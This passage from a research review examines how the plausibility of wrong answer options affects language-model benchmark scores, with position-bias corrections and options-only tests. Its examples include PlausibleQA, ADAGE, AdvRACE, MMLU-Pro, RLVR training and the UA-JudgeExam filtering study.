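
The other methods included readability formulas, the popularity of the answer on Wikipedia, and how easily a search program could find relevant passages. Asking LLaMA-3.3-70B to rate each question's difficulty from 0 to 100 gave a d of only 0.03 on Natural Questions and 0.46 on TriviaQA. The strongest of these other methods overall used a model's uncertainty about the correct answer. Readability formulas usually rated easier questions as harder, perhaps because a longer question often contains more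 clues.

Entropy also did much better than average plausibility. Despite the odd cases above, how evenly the scores are spread seems to matter more than how high they are, possibly because LLaMA has little basis for ranking one candidate above another when questions are about obscure subjects. An even spread may therefore partly reflect obscurity.

The popularity correction lowers the scores of well-known candidates by multiplying each score by (1 − α × popularity). Popularity runs from 0 to 1 and is based on Wikipedia page views, and α sets the strength of the correction. Mozafari and colleagues introduced the correction because LLaMA tended to list famous answers first. But they found no significant correlation between a candidate's popularity and its plausibility score, so it is unclear why the scores themselves needed correcting.

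In the worked example, the question is who is regarded as the father of modern behaviorism, and the recorded answer is John B. Watson. LLaMA gave B. F. Skinner a plausibility score of 80, the highest of the 20 candidates, and gave Albert Bandura 70. Skinner is much more popular on Wikipedia, so correcting for popularity with α at 0.5 lowers his score to 44.4 but Bandura's only to 56.9. Skinner drops from first place to fourth, although a person with a vague memory of behaviorism would probably name him. The correction improved the difficulty estimates on all four datasets, but the corrected scores are a doubtful guide for choosing distractors.

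Mozafari and colleagues chose α and the number of candidates by trying about 2,000 combinations. If they tried them on the same questions they used for the comparison, the full method had an advantage over its competitors.

Q-DAPS can also work on a question with no recorded answer. LLaMA then lists possible answers without being told which one to exclude, so the list can include the correct one. This made the estimates less accurate, as the table shows, but they were still more accurate than every other method's. The choice of scoring model had a larger effect. With Qwen2.5-7B in place of LLaMA-3.3-70B, d was still 0.84 on MuSiQue but fell to 0.15 on QASC, 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.32 on TriviaQA. On each of those last three, at least one competing method did better.

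A smaller trial with 250 questions from each dataset compared ways of getting the scores. List scores gave d values from 0.91 to 1.43, while pairwise comparisons gave 0.36 to 1.11 and did worse on every dataset, despite needing far more prompts. The finer pairwise scores in PlausibleQA may therefore be no better for this purpose than the rounded ones LLaMA wrote in a single pass.

Six people answered 240 of the questions in multiple-choice form, with the three most plausible candidates as distractors. Like the models, all six were more accurate on the half that Q-DAPS had labeled easy. When they rated the questions as easy or hard themselves, they agreed with 74% of the hard labels and just under 70% of the easy ones.

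### Measuring which wrong answers attract models

All the scores so far are judgments. Observed attraction instead measures how test-takers respond to the wrong answers. A tester can count how often each wrong answer is chosen, as examiners do with students, and can also look at the probability a language model gives each option, including the ones it does not choose.

Song and Park use these probabilities to calculate normalized residual entropy. They remove the option the model chose, rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and calculate the entropy. With k options, they divide the result by log₂(k − 1) so that it lies between 0 and 1.

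If a model gives its chosen option a probability of 0.70 and the others 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the probabilities of the unchosen options rescale to 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Their normalized entropy is 0.92, which means the remaining probability is spread fairly evenly among them. If the others instead get 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.27, because one option has almost all of the remaining probability.

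The value can be high even when the distractors are not tempting. A model that gives its choice a probability of 0.997 and each of the three other options 0.001 gets the maximum score of 1, although it has practically ruled the others out. Song and Park therefore also report the probability of the chosen option. When the model is wrong, the unchosen options include the correct answer, so the measure no longer describes only distractors.

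Of the four benchmarks, ARC had the highest average, at 0.57, and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, had the lowest, at 0.49. The three small models were also most accurate on ARC. The averages differed much more between models than between benchmarks. On CommonsenseQA with four options, Gemma-2-9B averaged 0.75, Llama-3-8B 0.39 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.32.

The models did not agree on individual questions either. Across pairs of the three small models, the average rank correlation ranged from 0.03 on MMLU to 0.18 on CommonsenseQA, and adding three larger models left it near zero. One model may spread its remaining probability evenly on a question where another does not. Song and Park therefore use the measure to describe whole benchmarks, not to judge single questions.

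A distractor's error share, the percentage of models' wrong answers that select it, measures plausibility more directly. If wrong answers were split evenly among three distractors, each would have an error share of 33.3%.

*ADAGE* (Haj Ahmed and Grissom, 2026) used error shares to check whether distractors designed to be more plausible attracted more errors. It tested 14 open models on proverbs in Arabic, Amharic and Japanese. Each question describes a situation, such as a teacher checking exam papers twice before handing them out, and asks which of four proverbs fits. One distractor shares the correct proverb's general theme. Another has a different theme but similar wording or meaning, according to a text-similarity model. The third has an unrelated theme.

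In Arabic, the similar proverb accounted for 34.4% of errors, the one on the same theme for 31.2%, and the unrelated one for 26.9%. These figures total only 92.5%, so they are approximate. The unrelated proverb also accounted for the fewest errors in Japanese, at 30.1%, but in Amharic the three shares were almost equal. Even the best model answered only 41.3% of the Amharic questions correctly, and a model that barely understands the options is no more likely to pick a plausible wrong answer than an implausible one.

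Ability had a similar effect within Arabic. For Gemma 3 27B, the strongest model in that language, the similar proverb's share of errors was 16.2 points higher than the unrelated one's, while the smallest model spread its errors evenly. A distractor can therefore appear weak because the test-takers know too little to be misled by it. Very capable test-takers, however, may make too few errors for the shares to be reliable.

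Error shares also don't show how often models answer incorrectly. If 98% of models answer a question correctly, only 1% choose a distractor that accounts for half the errors, well below the 5% that examiners look for.

### Whether models fall for the same wrong answer

If a distractor appeals to a common misconception, different models should choose it. Haj Ahmed and Grissom measured this with "error convergence". For each question, they calculated what share of the models that answered incorrectly chose the most popular distractor. The average was 0.65 in Arabic, 0.62 in Japanese and 0.53 in Amharic. They compared these figures with 0.33, the value if errors were spread perfectly evenly.

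That baseline is too low, because random choices rarely spread evenly. If two models choose at random among three distractors, they pick the same one a third of the time, which gives a convergence of 1, and different ones the rest of the time, which gives 0.5. The average is 0.67. If only one model is wrong, convergence is always 1.

The average expected from random choice falls slowly as more models are wrong. On a typical Amharic question, about ten of the 14 models were wrong. Random choice would then give about 0.49, so the observed 0.53 is barely above chance. On a typical Arabic question, about six were wrong, and random choice would give roughly 0.54. The observed 0.65 may reflect some shared mistakes, but far fewer than a comparison with 0.33 suggests.

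The MMStar study described in the previous section measured its baseline by shuffling answers between questions. Its models chose the same wrong option far more often than that baseline, which is much stronger evidence that models share mistakes. This result is compatible with Song and Park's near-zero correlations, which mostly concern how a model divides small amounts of probability among options it has rejected. Models may differ at random in those small probabilities and still choose the same option when they answer wrongly.

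### Plausible to people or plausible to models

*Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) introduces NEST, a video benchmark that provides a rare direct comparison of distractors written by people and by a language model. Its questions are about short clips of young children with the people around them, and some ask how one person responded to another's action. Each question of this kind has one distractor from a trained annotator and two from the model Qwen3-VL-32B, which had seen five frames of the clip and the annotators' notes.

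Seventeen models gave 7,645 wrong answers to 896 such questions. They chose the human-written distractor in 22.1% of these errors, compared with the 33.3% expected if errors were spread evenly across the three distractors. The two generated distractors accounted for the other 77.9%, or about 39% each. Because the models were wrong about half the time, they chose the human-written distractor in around 11% of all answers and each generated one in about 20%, so both kinds count as working distractors under the examiners' 5% rule.

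Generated distractors that were also correct probably explain little of the gap. Expert raters answered 94% of a sample of these questions correctly, which would be unlikely if many had two right answers. The experts made too few errors to show whether people also find the generated distractors more tempting. The annotators may have had a poor sense of what misleads a model, or Qwen may have written distractors that are more tempting to people as well as models.

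The purpose of the test determines which kind of plausibility matters. A teacher needs distractors that reflect students' misunderstandings, and the best evidence of these is how often students choose each option. A researcher testing language models needs distractors that models are likely to choose, so human ratings are useful mainly for confirming that an option is wrong and that there is an understandable reason to choose it.

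Using one model family to write and score the wrong answers may bias tests of models from that family. LLaMA did both for PlausibleQA, which Mozafari and colleagues then used to test several LLaMA models alongside others. Wrong answers that LLaMA rates as plausible could be especially hard for other LLaMA models, which probably make some of the same errors. Underwood and colleagues raise this concern about two models that wrote many of the distractors in their own benchmark. The answers could instead be easier for related models, if those models recognize and avoid the kind of wrong answer their family tends to write.

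Huynh and colleagues tested whether Qwen models avoided Qwen's distractors in NEST. If they did, the human-written distractor would account for a larger share of their errors than of other models' errors. Its share was slightly smaller, at 21.0% for Qwen models and 22.9% for the others, so there was no sign of avoidance. Huynh and colleagues caution that the comparison does not rule out other kinds of family bias.

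If LLaMA selects the hard options for a test and a LLaMA model then loses more accuracy on them than a Qwen model does, the LLaMA model may be less robust, or the options may be better matched to its weaknesses. A tester can separate the two explanations by repeating the test with the options that a Qwen model scores highest from the same candidates. If the LLaMA model still loses more accuracy, the choice of scorer is unlikely to be the reason.

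## What happens when the options are close together

The clearest way to measure the effect of distractors is to ask the same questions twice and change only the wrong options. Any systematic fall in accuracy then comes from the new distractors. Either the model mistook one of them for the correct answer, or one of them is also correct.

Mozafari and colleagues made this comparison with 1,000 questions from PlausibleQA. The hard version of each question used the three candidate answers with the highest plausibility scores as distractors, and the easy version used the three with the lowest. Eight models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, did worse on the hard version.

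LLaMA-3.3-70B scored the candidates, so the result suggests that its scores predict which options are difficult for other models. The comparison may understate how much the options matter, because even the easy ones were answers that LLaMA proposed as plausible. But it may overstate the effect if some of the hard options are also correct.

An option that is close for people may not be close for a model. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) gives an example of a distractor that misled many test-takers but got almost no probability from Qwen2.5-0.5B. That model is very small, but using small models did not generally bring the probabilities closer to people's choices.

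### Removing the competition

The city-name experiment by Song and Park makes the wrong options as easy as possible to rule out, because only the correct answer is still on topic. On CommonsenseQA, their fourth benchmark, accuracy rose from 83.4% to 99.1%. Such scores are weak evidence of what the models know, but they show that nearly all of the models' original errors depended on a plausible wrong option.

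In 21 of the thirty questions that models still missed, a city name was also a reasonable answer. The other nine may have faults of their own:

- Three seem to have a wrong key. One asks for a biotic (living) factor that could affect a population's growth, and the key is the destruction of the ozone layer. The better answer, a sudden reduction in animal food, was one of the original distractors.
- Three describe a scene that could continue in several ways. In one, a person stands before a running track and looks into the distance, and the key is that he runs down the track into a sand pit.
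- One asks for the probability of rolling a three. A spreadsheet had turned the correct answer, 1/6, into "6-Jan".
- One asks what Kramer's self-referential book might be about. The key is "coffee table", which makes sense only to someone who knows an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld*.
- One asks about all cases, but its key applies only to some.

Whether a scene is unclear is partly a matter of judgment. When two other people classified five of the HellaSwag failures, one agreed with the original detailed labels on two and the other on four. Still, when a model ranks Paris above the recorded answer, a reviewer has good reason to look at the question.

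### Distractors taken from the passage

An older experiment made the options harder instead of easier. *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduced AdvRACE, a set of altered versions of RACE, a reading test with passages and four-option questions from school English exams. Two of the versions replace the three incorrect options in each of the 4,934 test questions but keep the passage, question and correct answer.

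The first version extracts distractors from the passage. Si and colleagues trained ALBERT, a language model related to BERT, to find answers in a text. Because RACE's correct answers don't usually appear word for word in the passages, they inserted each one into its training passage. They didn't insert answers into the test passages, so ALBERT picked out the text that looked most like an answer. From its 20 most probable choices, they kept three that shared few words with each other or with the correct answer.

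The distractors in the second version came from UniLM, a model trained on RACE's own distractors to write new ones for a given passage and question. Si and colleagues took its 50 most probable suggestions and chose three whose wording differed enough from each other.

In one passage, a boy named Everett meets a town councilor, Mr. Hanson, and the question asks what Everett wants him to do. The correct answer is to provide money for a skateboard park. The original distractors include building an art center for children and reducing the size of the parking lot. The distractors extracted from the passage are "build the ramps", "provide", and "repair the fence, it will be a great place for a skateboard park". The last one repeats Everett's words but describes part of his plan, not his request. "Provide" is a fragment, so extraction does not always produce a good distractor.

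Four models were trained on the original RACE questions and tested on the new versions. For comparison, a third version kept the options but swapped neighboring letters in important words of the passage and question. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Original | Extracted distractors | Generated distractors | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 68.5 | 32.9 | 56.3 | 48.8 |
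| XLNet | 79.9 | 44.0 | 64.7 | 63.4 |
| RoBERTa | 83.7 | 48.8 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| ALBERT | 86.0 | 52.0 | 70.9 | 73.0 |
| Average relative loss | | 44.5 | 18.0 | 20.4 |

The losses in the last row are shares of each model's original score. Si and colleagues observed that better models generally lost a smaller share. With extracted distractors, this is because every model lost about the same amount, 34 to 36 percentage points, which is a smaller fraction of a higher score. ALBERT had also selected the extracted distractors, but it did not lose notably more to them than the other models did.

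To check that the questions were still answerable, professional annotators answered 50 from each version. They could mark a question as unanswerable, for example because it had several correct options. They accepted 98% of the questions with extracted distractors and got 95.9% right, which matches 47 out of 49. They got 93.9% right with generated distractors and 94.0% with swapped letters.

These samples are small, so one rejected question in 50 is compatible with a true fault rate of up to about 10%. Some of the extracted distractors in Si and colleagues' printed examples are also doubtful. One question asks why a boy came home in tears, and the correct answer is that he failed his Chinese exam. The distractor is "'zeroes' on his Chinese spelling test", which means nearly the same thing. The filter rejected phrases that shared many words with the correct answer, but it could not detect paraphrases.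 Even so, a fault rate of 10% would explain only a small part of a 35-point loss.

When Si and colleagues added questions with extracted distractors to RoBERTa's training data, its accuracy on the extracted version of the test rose from 48.8% to 89.4%, higher than its score on the original test. But a RoBERTa model trained and tested on the answer options alone scored 73.8% on the extracted version, where chance is 25%. Much of the improvement could therefore come from learning to recognize extracted phrases rather than from better reading.

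### More options and closer options

Adding options can also make a question harder. It lowers the chance of a correct blind guess and makes it more likely that at least one distractor is nearly as plausible as the correct answer.

Suppose a model does not know the answer to a question with n options, and for each distractor there is an independent probability p that the model cannot rule it out. The chance that at least one distractor remains is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. If the model guesses at random among the remaining options, its chance of being right is [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] / (np).

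| Probability that a distractor is a close rival | At least one rival, 4 options | At least one rival, 10 options | Correct by luck, 4 options | Correct by luck, 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 61% | 86% | 65% |
| 20% | 49% | 87% | 74% | 45% |
| 50% | 88% | 99.8% | 47% | 20% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 25% | 10% |

The usual drop in the guessing rate from 25% to 10% appears only in the last row, where the model can't rule out any distractors. If only one distractor in five is close to the correct answer, a model that guesses among the options it can't rule out is still right 45% of the time with ten options.

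*MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows how hard it can be to interpret a drop in scores. The team first removed 5,886 of MMLU's questions because more than half of eight small models had answered them correctly. They then added problems from other sources, which make up 43% of the final 12,032 questions. GPT-4-Turbo wrote six extra distractors for each question. Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged distractors that might be correct, and human experts removed those that were. After this review, 83% of the questions had ten options, and the average was 9.47.

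The prompt for writing the extra distractors includes an example about the structure of the United Nations Security Council. The correct answer is five permanent members with veto power and ten rotating members without it. One new distractor has seven permanent members with a veto and eight rotating members without one, and another gives the veto only to the rotating members. Knowing only that the permanent members have a veto is enough to reject the second distractor but not the first.

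Scores were 16 to 33 points lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, fell from 88.7% to 72.6%. If it picked at random on every MMLU question it couldn't answer, then it answered about 85% of the questions without guessing. Giving the same questions ten options instead of four would then have reduced its score to about 86%. Having fewer lucky guesses therefore explains only two or three points of the 16-point fall. The rest could come from closer distractors, the removal of easy questions or the new problems, but we can't tell which from the two scores alone.

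Song and Park made a smaller change, comparing the five-option CommonsenseQA with a four-option version that left out one distractor, chosen by its position. With the fifth option, Gemma-2-9B scored 4.2 points lower, Qwen2.5-7B 3.1 and Llama-3-8B 1.6. By the same calculation, the lower guessing rate accounts for about one point for Gemma and Qwen and 1.4 for Llama. Llama's drop is thus close to the drop expected from guessing alone, while the other two models seem to have sometimes preferred the added distractor. With 1,000 questions, differences this small are only suggestive.

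A larger experiment separates the two effects more clearly. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) combined the options of several questions about the same text into one list and asked models to match each question to its answer. For example, five four-option questions from QuALITY, a benchmark about long articles, make a list of 20 options. A control version used an equally long list in which every distractor was the correct answer to a question about a different article.

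Five open models averaged 75.8% with the usual four options and 59.6% with the combined list of 20. With 20 options and unrelated distractors, they averaged 84.2%, so having more options did not make the questions harder when the distractors were easy to dismiss.

Some tests deliberately use more options and make them closer together. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) builds MMLU-Robust by repeatedly adding plausible distractors to MMLU-Pro's ten options. This suits its purpose of making questions progressively harder, but a falling score could be due to either the number of options or their closeness.

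### What weak distractors let a model learn

Developers also use multiple-choice questions to train models by reinforcement learning. The model writes out its reasoning and chooses an option, and a program rewards it if the choice matches the answer key. The program does not check the reasoning, so a model can earn a reward for a lucky guess or for eliminating absurd options.

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, express the chance of choosing the correct answer after flawed reasoning as

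(1 − λ)s + λ/n

Here n is the number of options and λ is the weight of random guessing. The remaining weight goes to s, the model's tendency to prefer the correct answer over the distractors even though its reasoning is wrong. Weak distractors make s larger. If λ is 0.5, a model with wrong reasoning has a 0.45 chance of choosing the correct answer when there are ten options and s is 0.8. The chance falls to 0.35 when there are only two options but a stronger distractor lowers s to 0.2. Using fewer options can therefore reduce how often wrong reasoning is rewarded, if the distractors are strong enough.

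To test the effect of distractor strength, Guo and colleagues reduced MMLU-Pro questions to the correct answer and one distractor. They measured strength by the distractor's share of a model's errors. They then trained two models on different versions of these questions and tested them on questions with ten options. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Distractors during training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
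|---|---|---|
| The weakest one | 49.4 | 39.9 |
| One chosen at random | 52.4 | 46.7 |
| The strongest one | 53.2 | 47.0 |
| The full set | 58.6 | 50.1 |

Avoiding the weakest distractor mattered much more than finding the strongest, since the strongest improved on a random choice by less than one point. Models trained with the weakest distractor soon got many training questions right on every attempt, and they wrote shorter responses. The training method compares good and bad attempts at the same question, so the model learns nothing from a question it always gets right.

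The full set's advantage comes partly from its number of options. Models did best when the training and test questions had the same number of options. When Llama generated eight more distractors for each of its two-option questions and trained on the expanded questions, it scored 56.1%, which recovers more than half of the difference in score between training with a random distractor and training with the full set.

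Guo and colleagues also directly measured how often models were rewarded for correct choices with flawed reasoning. They used DeepSeek-V3.1 to judge whether the reasoning behind each response was sound, and people verified its judgments. Moving from two options to ten reduced this rate from 24.1% to 9.5%. In a separate comparison on medical questions, replacing weak distractors with stronger ones reduced it from 26.0% to 11.0%.

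The stronger distractors came from a procedure that repeatedly replaces the weakest distractor with one that misleads the model more often. Models trained on the improved questions averaged about two points higher on five medical benchmarks than models trained on the originals. But searching for more convincing wrong answers can also produce correct ones. For 4.4% of 5,000 questions, the procedure generated a distractor that meant the same as the correct answer, such as thiamine for vitamin B1. A separate check for equivalent answers removed these.

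### Results on models from 2026

The best recent models lose little accuracy when the options are close. Eltahir and colleagues tested eleven text models, with reasoning turned off where possible. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest, scored 95.5% on QuALITY with the usual options and 92.3% with the combined list. On RACE, its score fell from 96.3% to 92.9% when the list included the options of other questions about the same passage. The score of Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, fell from 89.5% to 63.7% on the same RACE questions.

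Some of the remaining loss may come from questions that have a second correct answer. Eltahir and colleagues had three models check the combined QuALITY lists, and at least two of the models found a possible second correct answer for 7.5% of the questions. That is more than twice Gemini 3.8 Flash's loss of 3.2 points, so second correct answers could account for all of that model's loss.

MMLU-Pro's ten options have also become much less of an obstacle. GPT-4o scored 53.5% in 2024 when it answered without reasoning first, and Gemini 3.8 Flash has since scored 89.8% the same way. Pooling the options from three questions into one list of 30 lowered Gemini's score only to 88.6%. The pooled questions shared only a broad subject, such as physics or law, so many of the added options were probably easy to rule out.

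Trick questions are another kind of test with tempting wrong answers. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions on everyday reasoning, and nine people without special training averaged 83.7%. Gemini 3 Pro led the leaderboard in November 2025 with 76.4%. According to the website Tabbit, Claude Fable 5.1 has since reached 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%. Each person answered only 25 questions, so the models' three-point lead over people is within sampling error. SimpleBench has no version with easier options, so its scores don't measure how much of the difficulty comes from the distractors.

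### What hard options reveal

Close options can expose partial knowledge. On the same QuALITY articles and questions, with the same correct answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.1% when the distractors concerned other articles, 70.4% with the original four options, and 46.7% with the combined list. For many questions, the model could evidently reject the original distractors but not identify the correct answer among a wider set. Eltahir and colleagues call the drop in accuracy from the original options to the combined list "elimination credit". It was 24 points for Qwen2.5-7B and three for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

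Close options can also expose reliance on word overlap. In AdvRACE, extracted distractors lowered the four models' accuracy by about 35 points on average, while generated ones lowered it by about 14. Si and colleagues attribute the difference to models matching words, since an extracted distractor repeats the passage exactly and the correct answer usually paraphrases it. Their training experiment offers some support, because training on extracted distractors also raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 62.3% to 76.2% on AddSent, in which misleading sentences echo the question. This evidence is indirect, since extracted and generated distractors also differ in other ways, including how often they are fragments or second correct answers.

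Close options can separate models that appear equal. On MMLU-Pro with its usual options, Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B all scored between 42.4% and 42.7%. With the combined lists, Qwen3-8B and Gemma both scored about 31%, but Qwen2.5-7B scored only 25.0%. The same can happen near the top of the scale. On RACE, Gemini 3.8 Flash beat the older Gemini 3.6 Flash by half a point with the usual options (96.3% to 95.8%) and by almost seven points with the combined lists (92.9% to 86.3%).

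## When the options reveal the answer without the question

Even when the wrong options are close to the right one, a model may not need the question to choose between them, because a distractor can suit its question well and still be recognizably false by itself. Suppose the question is why July is hot in the northern hemisphere, and the correct answer is that this half of the Earth leans toward the Sun in July. "The Earth is closest to the Sun in July" is a tempting distractor because many people think distance causes the seasons. But the Earth is closest to the Sun in January, so a model that knows this can reject the distractor without seeing the question. "The Earth is closest to the Sun in January" would be a stricter distractor. It is true, so a model can reject it only by seeing that it doesn't explain hot weather in July.

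The options-only test measures how much the options reveal about the correct answer. The tester hides the question, shows the model the options and asks it to choose one. If the options reveal nothing, the model should do no better than guessing, which gives 25% with four options. A higher score means that something in the options distinguishes the correct answers from the distractors. The model's score on the same benchmark with the questions shown is then weaker evidence that it understood them, even if the distractors looked plausible to the people who wrote them.

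### Models that answer without the question

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested four open models on ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, showing them only the answer options. They compared each score with a majority baseline, which always chooses the position where the correct answer appears most often. The models beat it significantly in 11 of 12 cases. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where LLaMA-2 70B scored 58.5%, about 33 points above the baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have helped.

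The models might also have memorized the answer keys during training. To check, Balepur and colleagues gave them each question with four copies of the correct answer, four blank options, or no options. Only a model that had memorized the correct letter could do well, and none did much better than the baseline. This rules out memorized letters, but a model could still have memorized the wording of a correct answer.

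In another experiment, the models evaluated each option separately, still without the question. On ARC and MMLU they did worse than when they were given all the options together. They had evidently been comparing the options, as a student might pick the only even number among odd ones.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the options-only test on twelve newer models, with and without written reasoning. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, some models that answered without reasoning did almost as well with the question hidden as with it visible. Reasoning widened that gap. It significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 model-benchmark combinations with the question visible, and in 15 with it hidden.

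The reasoning traces suggest that models found the answer in several ways. They sometimes recalled facts about the options, discarded false statements or looked for patterns. In other cases they reconstructed the question. Given oil, coal, trees and aluminum, one model considered that the question might be about a metal, decided that it was more probably about a renewable resource, and chose trees. Models also used shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number in the list.

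On ARC, when a model guessed at the hidden question and then chose the correct answer, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time. When it chose a wrong answer, its guess matched 9% of the time. This gap is expected because a model that guesses the right question will usually pick the right answer, but it shows that some sets of options nearly determine their question.

The traces are useful but uncertain evidence. More than 90% of the time, GPT-5 could identify from a trace which option the model had picked, so the traces match the choices, but they may leave out what caused those choices. Changing the options is a more direct check. One ARC question asks what best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the correct answer, the car engine, by choosing the only item that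 doesn't belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the car engine with a gas stove, it chose the glass bottle instead.

### How much there is to find

A model that is only prompted may miss clues that it would learn to use if trained. Chandak and colleagues therefore trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone, and tested it on questions it hadn't trained on. The last column of the table estimates the share of questions the model could answer this way without guessing, using the standard correction (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

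| Benchmark | Options | Accuracy without the question | Estimated share given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 2 | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 93% | 91% |

MMLU-Pro added model-written distractors to make guessing harder, but its correct answers are easier to pick out from the options alone than MMLU's. The added distractors may share a style that the correct answers lack. These scores measure what a model could learn from the options, and an ordinary model may use much less of that information. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% when shown MMLU-Pro's options without the questions.

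The last two rows concern GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag cleaned to fix its flaws. Without the question, prompted models did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained model did better. The cleaning had therefore removed clues that prompted models used and left others in place.

### UA-JudgeExam

A larger study, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026), tested whether filtering can solve the problem. Its dataset, UA-JudgeExam, contains 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine's Higher Qualification Commission of Judges published, with official keys, for candidates to the appeal courts. For a question about what a person under 14 may do independently, the key is "perform minor everyday transactions". One distractor replaces "minor" with "various", which looks similar in Ukrainian but isn't the Civil Code's wording. A reader who knows the code could reject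 that option without seeing the question.

Simple rules reveal little about which option is correct. Always choosing A scores 28.9%, and choosing the option with the most words scores 30.1%. Ovcharov also searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian laws for the opening words of each option, in case the correct answers were quoted and the wrong ones invented. In 19.6% of questions, exactly one option turned up, and it was correct in 65.1% of those. Counting every other question as wrong gives an accuracy of 12.8%, but guessing on the rest would raise it to about 33%, so quoted wording does help identify the correct answer. It doesn't seem to explain the models' choices, however, because the two models checked were not clearly better on questions whose correct answers were quoted.

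To filter the questions, Ovcharov showed each set of options to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, eight times in random orders. Ovcharov dropped the questions that Haiku got right at least five times, because random guessing would do that well only 2.7% of the time. Haiku was right in 38.3% of all trials. It got 1,419 questions right all eight times, compared with the 0.2 expected from random guessing.

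The filter kept 8,128 questions. On these, Haiku scored 20.4% without seeing the question, which is below chance because the filter favors questions on which Haiku prefers a distractor. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on the same set, also without seeing the questions, so Haiku's low score does not show that the options are free of clues to the answer. On a sample of 400 questions, GPT-5.6's score stayed between 46.3% and 52.4% under five different wordings of the prompt.

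### Correcting for position habit

A model can beat chance without reading the options if it favors a position where the correct answer often appears. Evaluators have to subtract the effect of this preference from the model's score before concluding that the options themselves reveal the answer.

Let a₁ to a₄ be the shares of questions on which a model picks each of the four positions, and k₁ to k₄ the shares on which the key is there. If the model's choice has nothing to do with the content of the options, it picks position 1 when the key is there on a share a₁k₁ of the questions, and likewise for the others. Its expected accuracy from habit alone is therefore

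a₁k₁ + a₂k₂ + a₃k₃ + a₄k₄

In the filtered set, the correct answer is A in 29.0% of questions, B in 24.5%, C in 24.1% and D in 22.3%. Llama 3.1 8B picks A 92% of the time, B almost never, C 7% and D 1%. From this position preference alone, it should score 0.92 × 0.290 + 0.07 × 0.241 + 0.01 × 0.223, or about 29%. It scored 29.2%, so the preference accounts for nearly all of its margin over the 25% expected from random guessing.

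| Model | Accuracy without the question | Expected from habit | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

Ovcharov tested eighteen models besides Haiku, and only the first four in the table gained more than 3.1 points from the content of the options.

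A second method needs no estimate of where the keys usually are. The tester puts the key in each of the four positions in turn and keeps the distractors in the same relative order. If the model's choice doesn't depend on the options' content, moving the key doesn't change how often the model picks each position. Its accuracy when the key is at A is then the rate at which it picks A, and the same holds for B, C and D. Because the model always picks one of the four positions, these rates add up to 1, so its average accuracy is exactly 0.25 even if it strongly prefers one position.

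Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows why this is useful. On 400 of the filtered questions, it was right 12.2% of the time with the key in first place and 65.0% with the key in last place. It has a strong position habit, picking the last option 45.0% of the time overall and the first 7.7%, but the content of the options also seems to affect its choices. Its accuracies for the four key positions add up to 1.427, an average of 0.357, compared with 0.25 for a model that ignores content. GPT-5.6 has almost no position habit, and its accuracies add up to 2.009, an average of 0.502. For Amazon's Nova Pro the sum was 1.085, which is within sampling error of the 1 expected from a model that ignores content.

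Shuffling the options, the usual remedy for position habit, would not have removed Sonnet's excess or GPT-5.6's.

### Why the filter did not transfer

The filter did find questions with revealing options. On a sample of the questions it rejected, eleven of the twelve first-round models scored between 51.8% and 78.9% from the options alone. But it could remove only the questions whose options Haiku recognized as revealing. A model that has more legal knowledge can detect false statements that Haiku misses, and questions with such statements pass the filter.

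Another possible explanation is that the models memorized the exam, since its questions and keys have been public since July 2024. To test this, Ovcharov hid one distractor and asked models to reproduce it, because its wording is the examiner's own and can't be worked out from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced it almost word for word in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so both may have seen some of the exam. Yet they were no better at answering those questions from the options alone. Ovcharov did not run this test on GPT-5.6, which had the largest excess.

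The result comes from one exam and one filtering model, so it doesn't show that every filter fails. Ovcharov suggests filtering with several models from different companies and accepting a smaller benchmark. Stronger models might still get past such a filter, although that is a prediction. So far, the link between a model's ability and its success at answering without the question depends mostly on the two strongest performers in the first round.

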